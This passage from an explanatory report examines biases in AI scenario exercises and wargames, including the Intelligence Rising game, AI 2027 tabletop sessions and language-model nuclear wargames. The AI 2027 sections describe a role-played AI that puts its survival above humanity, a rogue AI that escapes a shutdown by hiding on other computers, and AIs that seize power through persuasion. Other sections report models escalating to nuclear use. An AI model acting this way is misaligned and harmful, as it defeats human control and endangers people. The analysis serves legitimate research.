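They argue that a convincing scenario also runs downhill, meaning that each step looks like the normal result of the one before. They expected this to cause two biases. First, people would overestimate the probability of futures with dramatic turning points and underestimate that of slow change. If so, they would judge Washington's "Slow" scenario too unlikely compared with "Fast". Second, people would judge an event with one good story behind it more likely than an event that could happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. Both were hypotheses, since there was little research on the subject at the time.

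### Imagining and explaining an outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment from before the 1976 American presidential election. In it, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then gave him better chances than the others did, although both groups had followed the same campaign.

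In Carroll's second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Imagining a good season made students more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it didn't have the same effect on their predictions of the team's season record. Carroll also asked some students in each experiment to explain the outcome they had imagined, and this made no further difference.

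Other researchers studied the effect of explaining an event. Hirt and Markman (1995) review this work in *Multiple Explanation*, starting with a 1977 experiment. Participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have committed suicide, for example, or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but still thought it more likely after explaining it. Later experiments found the same effect for elections, sports and people's own success at solving anagrams. In one, participants explained a theory about society and were still more confident in it a week later.

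Hirt and Markman describe two accounts of why this happens. In the first, people who have explained an outcome easily recall the reasons for it when they give their estimate, and recall fewer reasons for other outcomes. The psychologist Derek Koehler proposed the second, in which people temporarily assume the outcome is true and then notice how well the evidence fits it. Facilitators encourage this assumption when they tell a group that it is 2030 and AI has taken over most office work, and then ask the group to explain how that happened.

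### Returning to the same future

Participants in a long exercise may imagine the same future several times as they read a scenario, discuss it, test a policy against it and vote on it. *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) tested the effect of imagining an event repeatedly. Thirty students listed people, places and objects they knew, and the researchers combined these at random so that the events would be new. The students had 12.5 seconds to imagine each positive, negative or neutral event, which had to take place within five years. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* (Szpunar, Jing and colleagues, 2015) used the same method and gives an example of a negative event: a friend borrows the participant's phone, drops it and breaks it.

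The students imagined all 90 events on one day. On the next day they imagined half of them once and the other half four times, then rated how plausible each event was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Kind of event | Imagined once that day | Imagined four times that day |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 (not a significant rise) |

Students at first rated emotional events as less plausible than neutral ones, but the difference disappeared after they imagined the events repeatedly. Students whose plausibility ratings rose more also tended to report larger increases in how easily they could imagine the events (a correlation of 0.42), how much detail they saw (0.38) and how strongly the events aroused them (0.59). These correlations can't show which of the three, if any, caused the rise in plausibility.

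The result is relevant to AI exercises because many AI scenarios are frightening or hopeful, but it doesn't show that repetition would raise a probability estimate. Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility rather than likelihood because they expected likelihood ratings for such invented events to cluster at the bottom of the scale. Even after four repetitions, average plausibility ratings stayed below the midpoint.

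Repeatedly imagining an event can also make it seem less plausible. Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017) cite evidence that this happens when people imagine an alternative version of a past event. In the cited study, *Coming to Grips With the Past* (2013), De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter suggest that people compare the alternative with what really happened, and repetition makes them notice how much would have had to be different. An organiser could try to prompt a similar comparison by asking participants what would have to change between today and the imagined future.

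### Why added detail can make a story more convincing

Here is an invented scenario about accountants. The middle column gives the probability of each step if all the earlier steps have happened, and the last column gives the running product of these probabilities.

| Step | Probability, given the steps before | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI can do most of a junior accountant's work. | 0.9 | 0.9 |
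| By 2032, most large firms use it for that work. | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| These firms halve the number of trainees they hire. | 0.6 | 0.378 |
| By 2040, there is a shortage of senior accountants. | 0.5 | 0.189 |

Every step has at least an even chance, but the whole story has less than one chance in five. Readers are unlikely to notice this drop. Kahneman and Tversky concluded from informal observations that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links. Someone who judged the accountants' story by its weakest link would give it 50 percent. A story of ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance, has no weak link, but its probability is only 35 percent.

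The probability of this particular story is 0.189. The probability of a shortage by 2040 is higher, because a shortage could also happen in other ways, such as many senior accountants retiring early.

Adding a step can never make a story more probable. For any two events A and B, the probability of both is P(A) × P(B given A), which can't be greater than P(A). People make a conjunction error when they judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

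Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 participants at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average answer of 0.14 percent. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations, and gave an average of 0.47 percent. This was more than three times as high, although the second event cannot happen without the first. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations that they might not have thought of themselves.

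The pattern was the same with 245 students. Those who read about a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people put its probability at 2.2 percent on average. Those who read about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood put the probability at 3.1 percent.

Each forecaster and student saw only one version of an event, so none of them could notice the contradiction. Participants in a scenario exercise usually can't either, because they read the detailed story and never have to judge the outcome on its own. An organiser can fix this by asking them to estimate the probability of both the story and the outcome.

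One objection is that people may misread the question, for example by taking "A and B" to mean "B, if A happens". To test whether the error depends on such wording, Tversky and Kahneman had students bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. The students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up on successive rolls. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65 percent preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without the first green. That was a mistake, because the longer sequence can't come up without the shorter one. The question contained neither "probability" nor "and", so misreading those words can't explain the choice. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce errors, so their results don't show how often people make them in ordinary life.

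They also found ways to reduce the errors. In one problem, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. On average they answered 18 percent and 30 percent, and 65 percent of the students gave the second group a higher figure than the first. Small changes to the questions helped a great deal:

| Version of the questions | Students who made the error |
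|---|---|
| Percentages, as above | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating the share of men over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after first estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

This suggests asking scenario participants for the probability of each step before asking about the whole story. An organiser could also ask in how many of 100 possible futures the story would come true. That may help less than it did in the health survey, because 100 futures are much harder to picture and count than 100 men. Tversky and Kahneman had much less success with a problem about the personality of a woman called Linda, because many people stuck to their first impression even after reading the correct argument.

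### When the parts add up to more than the whole

People can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate an event because they don't think of all the ways it could happen. Suppose a participant gives a 35 percent chance that AI will cause a blackout affecting more than a million people before 2035. The organiser then asks about four possible main causes of the first such blackout:

- An attacker uses AI to break into the grid's control systems.
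- An AI system that runs part of the grid makes a mistake.
- AI traders disrupt the electricity market.
- Data centres that train AI suddenly disconnect and destabilise the grid.

The participant gives each of the four possible causes a probability of 15 percent. Only one can be the main cause of the first blackout, so the probabilities can be added, which gives 60 percent. If the four estimates are right, the total can't be 35 percent.

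The best-known explanation is support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994. They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so people can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. A description's support is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for its alternative B, the judged probability of A is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

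In the example, the word "blackout" might bring to mind reasons with a strength of 35, against 65 for "no blackout", which gives a judged probability of 35 percent. Listing the four causes, which is called unpacking, describes the same event but brings more reasons to mind. If support for a blackout rises to 97.5 while support for the alternative stays at 65, the judged probability rises to 97.5 / 162.5, or 60 percent.

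Kahneman and Tversky had already pointed out that this makes planners too optimistic. A plan consists of steps that should each work, but it can fail in many ways. If a project could fail in 20 independent ways, each with a probability of 5 percent, it has a 64 percent chance of failing.

To spot the problem, an organiser can ask for the total first and the parts later, then add up the parts. Before correcting anything, the organiser should check that the parts exclude one another. If several of the four problems could happen before 2035, and the question is whether at least one will, adding the percentages counts some futures more than once. Four problems at 15 percent each add up to 60 percent, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48 percent, if they are independent, and 15 percent if they always occur together. A total of 35 percent could therefore be correct if the problems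 tend to occur together.

If the causes do exclude one another, the participant should see both sets of numbers and revise them until they agree. The mismatch doesn't show which number to change, so the participant could raise the total to 60 percent, cut each cause to just under 9 percent, or settle somewhere in between. The list also needs a fifth category for "some other cause".

Unpacking can make the total estimate too high, especially when the list is long. The language model that Fröhling and colleagues used produced an average of 27 to 47 distinct risks for each use of AI. If 47 independent risks each have a probability of 2 percent, the chance of at least one is 61 percent. At 0.2 percent each, it is 9 percent. Few people can tell 2 percent from 0.2 percent by intuition, so the total for such a list is unreliable without better evidence about the individual risks.

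Examples can also lead people to give a small probability more weight, even when the examples add no evidence. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder suspect whose DNA matched a sample from the crime. The jurors took the possibility of a coincidental match more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match. Some of the wording changes that made this easier did not affect the strength of the evidence.

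### Do pictures protect people from these errors?

People who can see a situation don't have to imagine it from a description, so pictures might prevent conjunction errors. *Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020) tested this with simple physical scenes. In clips of about 0.7 seconds, a pink sphere fell towards a hole in a field while a cannonball flew across the screen. Each clip stopped before the two could meet. Sixty people estimated how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass. At another point they saw the same scene, mirrored half the time, and estimated how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass.

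The average was 37.4 percent for the grass alone and 44.7 percent for the collision and the grass together. In all, 72 percent of the participants rated the two events together higher on average. A second experiment with 180 people tried three wordings, including one that asked how likely it was that "both will happen". The averages were 39.4 and 46.5 percent, and the wording made no significant difference. A third experiment, with 100 people, used new scenes:

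| Scene | One event | Two events together |
|---|---|---|
| Two balls fly out of tubes towards a bucket | 33.1% | 43.2% |
| A ball might bounce off a wall into a tube | 31.0% | 34.7% |
| A still picture of a tower of blocks that might fall | 40.0% | 44.8% |

For the tower, the added statement was about whether a particular block was heavy or light, so the error doesn't require a collision or a moving image.

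These results are evidence against the idea that people run a scene in their minds many times and count the outcomes. People who did that would never make a conjunction error, because every run that contains both events also contains each of them. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes use a rule of thumb instead, or combine their imagined runs in a biased way.

People in the experiments still made the error when they could see the scene. The experiments can't show whether pictures make the error more or less common, because no group was given the same scenes in words. The questions were also in words, and the longer one mentioned a collision that would knock the sphere off course. A picture of an AI future would probably help less than these clips did, since a photorealistic image of a street full of delivery robots shows the outcome but none of the steps that led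 to it.

### Failures people think of and failures they read about

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the event. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) also covers events that participants came up with themselves. The researchers gave each of 960 people in the United States one of 24 situations involving Waso, an invented chatbot. Half of the versions described only the situation, such as asking Waso for recipes to cook for a friend with a nut allergy. Participants then named something that could go wrong and said how likely it was. The other versions also described a failure, such as a recipe that contains nuts without a warning, and participants said how likely that failure was.

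People asked to think of a failure mostly named poor output (27.8 percent of answers) or hallucination, where a chatbot presents false claims as facts (26.7 percent). They rarely mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect data. But when people read about failures, they tended to find those caused by how people use AI most likely. Everyone who read about students having Waso write their essays considered this very likely, while only one person said the same about a chatbot that answers with gibberish.

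The failures that came to mind first weren't the ones people judged most likely when they read about them. Li and colleagues think people name failures they have experienced themselves and may know about misuse from the news. The survey's design probably adds to the difference. Most of the situations cast participants as ordinary users, which gave them little reason to think about someone with bad intentions.

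The survey can't show whether describing a failure makes it seem more likely. Only about 20 people saw each version, and the two groups judged different failures. The groups also answered different questions: one judged how likely a failure was "in a real-world scenario like this", and the other how likely it was to happen "in the real world". These questions differ because, with so many people using chatbots, even a failure that is very rare in any one conversation will almost certainly happen to somebody. A proper test would ask both groups the same question about the same failure, after only one group had imagined it.

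Li and colleagues also note that their participants considered most of the failures and harms likely, whereas an earlier survey of risks from chatbots found that people considered most of them unlikely. They suspect that their concrete stories explain the difference. That would fit Carroll's experiments, but the two surveys differed in other ways too.

### When a higher probability is a correction

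Some of Li and colleagues' participants may have left out malicious use because it never occurred to them. If someone like that reads a realistic account of an AI-assisted fraud and raises their estimate from 1 percent to 10 percent, the new estimate may well be better. Tversky and Kahneman warned against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, but they also thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible.

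Carroll's election experiment shows why a rise in an event's judged probability is, by itself, little evidence of better judgment. Carter won, so the students assigned to imagine a Carter victory made better predictions on average than those assigned to imagine a Ford victory, even though they had no better evidence.

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, but imagining other outcomes as well can reduce this bias. Dougherty, Gettys and Thomas (1997), in *The Role of Mental Simulation in Judgments of Likelihood*, found that the judged probability of a main causal story depends on whether people generate one story or several. In three experiments by Hirt and Markman, participants explained either one or two hypothetical outcomes before estimating what would happen. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias, even if it wasn't the opposite of the first.

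Hirt and Markman's results suggested that this happens because explaining a second outcome leads people to consider further outcomes that nobody had mentioned. The results fit this explanation better than two others they considered, that people average the two outcomes they explained or that they become confused and choose the middle of the scale. The effect depended on how plausible people found the alternative, so one that nobody believes is unlikely to help.

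A group that has focused on a single storyline such as *AI 2027* should therefore explain at least one other plausible course of events before anyone estimates a probability. The organiser can then ask people who changed their estimates why they did so. A participant who names a step or fact they hadn't considered has a reason for the new estimate, while one who says only that the future now feels more real probably doesn't. Even a good reason doesn't guarantee a better forecast. To find out whether the forecasts improved, researchers have to compare the estimates with what later happens, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock has done in his work on scenario exercises and forecasting training.

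## Playing a role inside the scenario

Someone reading a scenario about an AI race can spend an evening on it and conclude that everyone should slow down. In a tabletop exercise, the same person might be running one of the companies, with a few minutes to decide and no way of knowing what the rival company will do. Players, unlike readers, also change what happens in the scenario. Exercises are therefore good at showing how plans conflict, but it is often hard to tell whether an outcome came from the players or the designers.

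### How a game runs

Intelligence Rising is one of the best-documented games about AI. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge started with unstructured role-play in 2017 and turned it into a game with rules in 2019. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that usually has four teams, representing the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power (mainly military) and cyber power. Each team also has its own conditions for winning, and under some conditions every team loses.

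A turn covers about two years. The teams negotiate, and then each one commits to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of. Each team also divides its research effort using a "technology tree", a chart of which AI advances make others possible. Teams can keep their actions and research secret, and no team sees the others' choices until all have committed.

The facilitator then decides what happens. Suppose the American government offers more visas to AI researchers while China secretly tries to copy Alphabet's research. The facilitator announces the visas to everyone, uses the teams' scores and a dice roll to determine whether the theft succeeds, and tells China the result privately. A score for global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, rises or falls with events. The technology at the top of the technology tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change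 society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, another dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

Because players can try anything, the rules can't cover every move, and the facilitator has to rule on the rest. If the American team tries to nationalise an AI company, for instance, the facilitator may require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit. Some war games leave these rulings to separate adjudicators, known as a white cell, partly so that players don't suspect the facilitator of steering the story.

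A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Gruetzemacher told Axios that the designers had tried hard to shorten it and that "it just doesn't work". They also made an online version, but players tended to lose interest or answer emails.

After the game, players step out of their roles and explain what they did. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, consider this debrief essential because much of a war game's value lies in how and why players reached their decisions. A list of moves might show that a company broke a treaty, but only the player can say whether they thought a real executive would have done so or were tired after hours of play and wanted to win.

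### What a role changes

The end of Intelligence Rising gives the clearest sign that roles affect people's choices. At least 39 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed included people who worked, or were training to work, on AI or AI policy, and many players already knew about the dangers of advanced AI. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. Yet no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all the games.

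This suggests that competition can override what people believe, which a discussion of the same scenario might never reveal, because participants can favour caution without giving anything up. But a game also makes it easier to be reckless. Deployment comes at the very end, and a player who gambles with humanity and loses suffers no real harm. Some teams did pause earlier, before they reached the most advanced systems, and the facilitators recall that this often prevented a catastrophe. So players were willing to be cautious, but not when they were about to win. Real executives might feel the same temptation, though they would face the consequences.

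Players also have to pursue aims they may not share or even understand. Most players of Intelligence Rising came from Europe and the United States, and they were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. Even Americans struggled when an election in the game required them to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one. The facilitators add that a confident portrayal may be inaccurate.

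That affects how to interpret one of their more surprising observations, that teams playing China tended to be more predictable than teams playing the United States and at least as serious about safety. The observation is mainly evidence of how educated Westerners imagine the Chinese government. To learn how Chinese officials would act, somebody would have to run the game with people who know them well.

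### What three facilitators remember

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. Most had 8 to 12 players. Five were at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. Existing groups such as think tanks, university courses and AI companies arranged the others.

According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, technology companies almost always raced when their research was public, and they often neglected safety until late in the game. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events across all the games. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its system. Players rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when they did, somebody often broke the agreement. In about a third of the most recent games, competition over computing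 power led China to seize Taiwan's main chip factories.

These findings come from the memories of three facilitators, Gruetzemacher, Avin and Fox, not from measurements of the players. A fourth author, Saeri, who had not run any games, organised the questioning. The facilitators agreed on three questions, answered them separately, and then grouped their answers using virtual sticky notes. They could refresh their memories with forms they had filled in after games, but these covered only 17 of the 43 games. This is why the paper mostly reports that something happened "often" or "in most games" and rarely gives a count.

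The three sensibly answered separately, but they had been exchanging ideas for years. They had also helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and written the paper. They acknowledge all this and say it may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

The facilitators' views changed too. They became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, provided that Western countries kept their autonomy. These may be reasonable lessons, but each facilitator had run 15 to 20 games, and repeatedly imagining an event can make it seem more plausible, as it did in Szpunar and Schacter's experiment. A facilitator who comes to expect war may also unintentionally make rulings that lead to war more often.

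The facilitators of Intelligence Rising believe the game can greatly change players' beliefs, for example by making rapid change seem possible and teaching humility about plans. They describe this as an impression from talking to players during and just after games. Their paper announces a separate study that uses surveys and interviews to measure the effect on players more rigorously. Until its results are available, the 43 games are better evidence of what happens in the game than of what players learn from it.

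### What the rules put in

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the rules and game pieces connected with each recurring pattern. The table separates what the game's design supplied from what players did with it, based on this list and their description of the game.

| Recurring pattern | What the design supplied | What the players did |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race. | Research brings a team closer to winning. | They poached talent and left safety work until late. |
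| Teams steal AI research. | Every team has a cyber score and can act in secret. | They used it widely, and allies sometimes pooled theirs for defence. |
| Governments react too late. | AI advances quickly, and companies race ahead unless governments act early. | They dealt with the problems of existing products and neglected future ones. |
| American policy swings. | A dice roll decides an election every two turns. | They decided how the new president would behave. |
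| China's government and its company act as one. | Facilitators make nationalisation easier in China than in the West. | They sat at one table and planned together without instructions to do so. |

The last row contains the best candidate for a discovery. The facilitators presented the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, but the players merged them. This may still reflect a stereotype the players brought with them, but the rules didn't require it.

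The late reaction of governments is much closer to an assumption. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously. They also gave each government only two policy actions per turn and made players invent the policies themselves. In 2023 they added a "policy tree" based on research into AI regulation, but the paper leaves out the games that used it. Comparing those games with the earlier ones could show whether governments still fall behind when players don't have to invent every policy.

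The rules also affect how fragile agreements look. After the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it wants to comply or try to cheat, and usually at least one tries to cheat. This can happen even when most parties are honest. If four parties each have an 80 percent chance of complying and decide independently, all four will comply in about 41 percent of games (0.8⁴), and at least one will try to cheat in the other 59 percent. The question itself may also give players the idea of cheating.

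Deployment works in a similar way. Several teams often reach radically transformative AI on the final turn, each rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system is equally likely to be safe, the game therefore makes a close race more dangerous than a race with a single winner. The designers may well be right, but the support for this comes from their reasons for choosing the rule, and running the game another 43 times wouldn't add to it.

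A game whose rules reward speed can show that intelligent people who understand the danger will still race under those rules. That is useful to know if the rules resemble the real incentives, but researchers have to study companies and governments to find out whether they do. The game on its own therefore can't support Axios's claim that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition.

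### Two versions of the AI 2027 game

AI Futures Project runs a game set in the world of its scenario, in which the AI is one of the roles. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls an afternoon session with about a dozen people around a conference table. One played the American president, another the chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

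Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI. A dice roll decided its values. It wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Adler points out that no human player is a superintelligence, so the plans in the game are probably worse than the ones a real superintelligence would make. The facilitator can limit the AI to what its player can think of, which makes it too weak, or let it succeed without a convincing plan, which assumes that a superintelligence would succeed.

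*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game that ended in the second way. Its players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. After an AI openly went rogue, they shut it down worldwide and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few other computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everybody, perhaps by a method none of them would think of, so they judged that they had lost. They may have been right, but they based the ending on their shared belief about superintelligence instead of playing it out. Sceptics could have made the same moves and declared victory.

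Changing a single role can also reverse the result. One person who played two variants of the AI Futures Project game published a comparison of them. In "Plan A", the American government was far more alarmed about AI, and more competent, than the player expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the alarmed and competent one, the other human players behaved as expected, and the AIs won easily.

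The player explains this in terms of bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and more influence over other countries. If it proposes a pause and China refuses, it can go back to winning the race, so China has good reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. When China proposes the pause, it has little to offer an American government that isn't worried about losing control of AI. In the game, China couldn't even persuade partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

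This argument is useful, and people can examine it without playing, but the two games are weak evidence for it because they may have differed in more than one way. The AI's goals are drawn at random, so the humans may have faced an easier AI in one game. Kokotajlo thought China could have bargained more aggressively. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to build support. An earlier start might have changed the result as much as the change of government did.

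The same game produced a smaller insight that depends less on who won. Missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan's chip production more important. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips equals 50 months of Taiwanese production, so one month's output adds 2 percent to the stock. If an attack destroys four fifths of the chips, a month's output adds 10 percent to what remains. This connection holds whether or not such an attack is likely. The players found it by working through the scenario, while an analyst writing about missiles and another writing about chip supply could both have missed it.

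Other results depended on a ruling about what AI can do. The AIs in "Optimal China" gained power largely by persuasion, since every important human needed an AI adviser to keep up. The player wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. A facilitator who expected them to be less persuasive would run a very different game.

Designers also decide when the game ends. Intelligence Rising generally stops once a team deploys the most advanced AI, so players get little chance to explore how countries would live with such a system. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game that also covers this later period. Tsunami explores how national leaders might develop artificial general intelligence, which RAND defines as AI that equals humans in most or all domains, and integrate it into their societies while facing economic, military and cultural problems. It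 also explores how this could change relations between countries. RAND separates the lessons about countries' behaviour from those about game design. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, by contrast, players form one committee that advises the American government, so they need to reach agreement more than outwit an opponent.

### Language models as players

People are expensive to bring together, and no two groups are alike. Language models can play the same war game hundreds of times while a researcher changes one rule. Researchers have mostly used them to study nuclear crises. The models escalate readily in these games, and researchers disagree about whether the models or the games are the cause.

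In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announced intention. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up.

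Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It was restrained without one and lost all four of its games against other models, but it won six out of eight with one. On Payne's scale, where 450 marks tactical nuclear use and 1,000 all-out nuclear war, the median of its highest moves rose from 175 to 900. Payne suggests that safety training gave the model a preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. But he acknowledges that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so its effect can't be fully separated from that of the rest of the story.

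Some of the behaviour came directly from the instructions. Claude, playing a rising power, justified an attack by quoting the scenario's line that "this opportunity may not come again". Payne counts such reasoning as support for the theory that shifts in power lead countries to seize their chance, but the support is weak because the models were repeating the scenario's text. The rules also caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. They included random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and in both wars an accident raised a lesser move by GPT-5.2 to the maximum.

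League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar results when they gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players set their own goals and could make any move. They avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

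League and Dawson therefore suspect that the goals in a game, and not the models' dispositions, cause the escalation. They ran each set-up only a few times, and they point out that their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways:

| | Players set their own goals | The game sets the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Players can make any move | League and Dawson's first two set-ups: no war | League and Dawson's third set-up: nuclear use |
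| Players choose from a list | Neither study tested this | Payne: tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games |

Even the cells that have results aren't strictly comparable, because the scenarios differed as well. League and Dawson propose filling in all four cells using one model and one scenario, which they estimate would take a few hundred runs.

Panda and Reddie blame the texts that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, whose team also runs war games with language models, suspects the training data too. The Decoder reported that Schneider compared the models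 to Curtis LeMay, an American general known for his aggressive stance on nuclear weapons. This explanation is plausible but can't be complete, since the models in League and Dawson's first games had presumably learned from much the same books and still found a way out of the conflict. The books might make models more likely to escalate once a game requires them to win.

There is good evidence that both the model and the game matter. In one of Payne's scenarios, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while Claude and Gemini, playing the same scenario, reached strategic nuclear threats in a game of 16 turns, so the models must have made a difference. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, summarise a study by Jensen and colleagues in which models gave very different answers to the same geopolitical questions.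 Those models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, so the role mattered too.

In Elbaum and Panter's own experiment, a small change to the instructions was enough to change the result. They used an existing game in which one model plays eight countries for 14 days, and added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800. When the added words asked the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Adding a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 percent. They tested one small model, with ten runs for each version. Elbaum and Panter find the result reassuring because users can reduce escalation without technical skills. However, League and Dawson's instruction to Red was also short, and nuclear strikes followed.

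Calling something a game can also affect whether a model takes part. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear attack. When the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game about a fictional resource called oranium, all nine models played. Only one of the two countries in the game had nuclear weapons, and it would win by launching them. A model that launches under those rules shows that it can find the winning move, but not that it would recommend a nuclear attack to a government.

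### What this means for games with people

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models show how the models behave, but very little about how people would handle a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson mostly agree, but they expect leaders to rely increasingly on AI advice, which makes the models' behaviour worth studying in its own right. Neither position justifies using Payne's 95 percent figure as an estimate of what human leaders would do.

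The dispute is also a warning for human games, because designers give people goals, deadlines and lists of options too. League and Dawson say that games give players a strong bias towards action. Someone who has set aside an afternoon to play the president of the United States is unlikely to spend it doing nothing, even when a real president would wait. If the designer also writes in the role sheet that the president must not let China win, the player starts the game with an instruction to race.

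Repeating the game doesn't remove such a bias. League and Dawson compare it to a butcher who weighs a steak a hundred times with his thumb on the scale and gets a very precise wrong answer. They are describing many runs of a single model, but the comparison also applies to 43 games with largely the same rules and the same three facilitators. Using different players reduces the influence of any one person's quirks, but not the effect of a rule that pushes all of them in the same direction.

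An organiser with enough players for two games could change one thing between them, such as giving the company team the goal of deploying first in one game and of staying in business for ten years in the other. If only the first team races, the goal probably matters more than anything the players believe about AI, though two games can't rule out chance. The comparison of "Plan A" with "Optimal China" would be more informative if both games had given the AI the same goals and started at the same date. Organisers can also have teams swap roles halfway through, which helps to show whether a country's policy comes from the role or from the person playing it.

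Few organisers can run many such comparisons with people. Panda and Reddie suggest using language models to look for contradictions and implausible events in a scenario before anyone plays it. A designer could also run the whole game with models to see which rules change the ending, then test only those rules with people. But the models may miss some rules that matter. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened, apparently because the models were reproducing the historical record. A designer who trusted those runs would have concluded that none of the rules affected the invasion.

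## How exercises produce strategies

A ministry that holds a scenario exercise usually wants it to produce proposals. The organiser can put players in a crisis and note what they lack, have people read about a harm and ask them who should prevent it, or have a group describe a future it wants and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. Somebody then has to compare the proposals across different futures, because an action that helps in one may be useless in another.

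### Asking players what they lacked in a crisis

RAND's "Day After AGI" games begin after something has gone wrong. Girven, who works on the Infinite Potential platform that RAND uses for the games, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND expects governments to make much of their policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain to address mainly in advance. But officials can still work out beforehand what they would need in a crisis.

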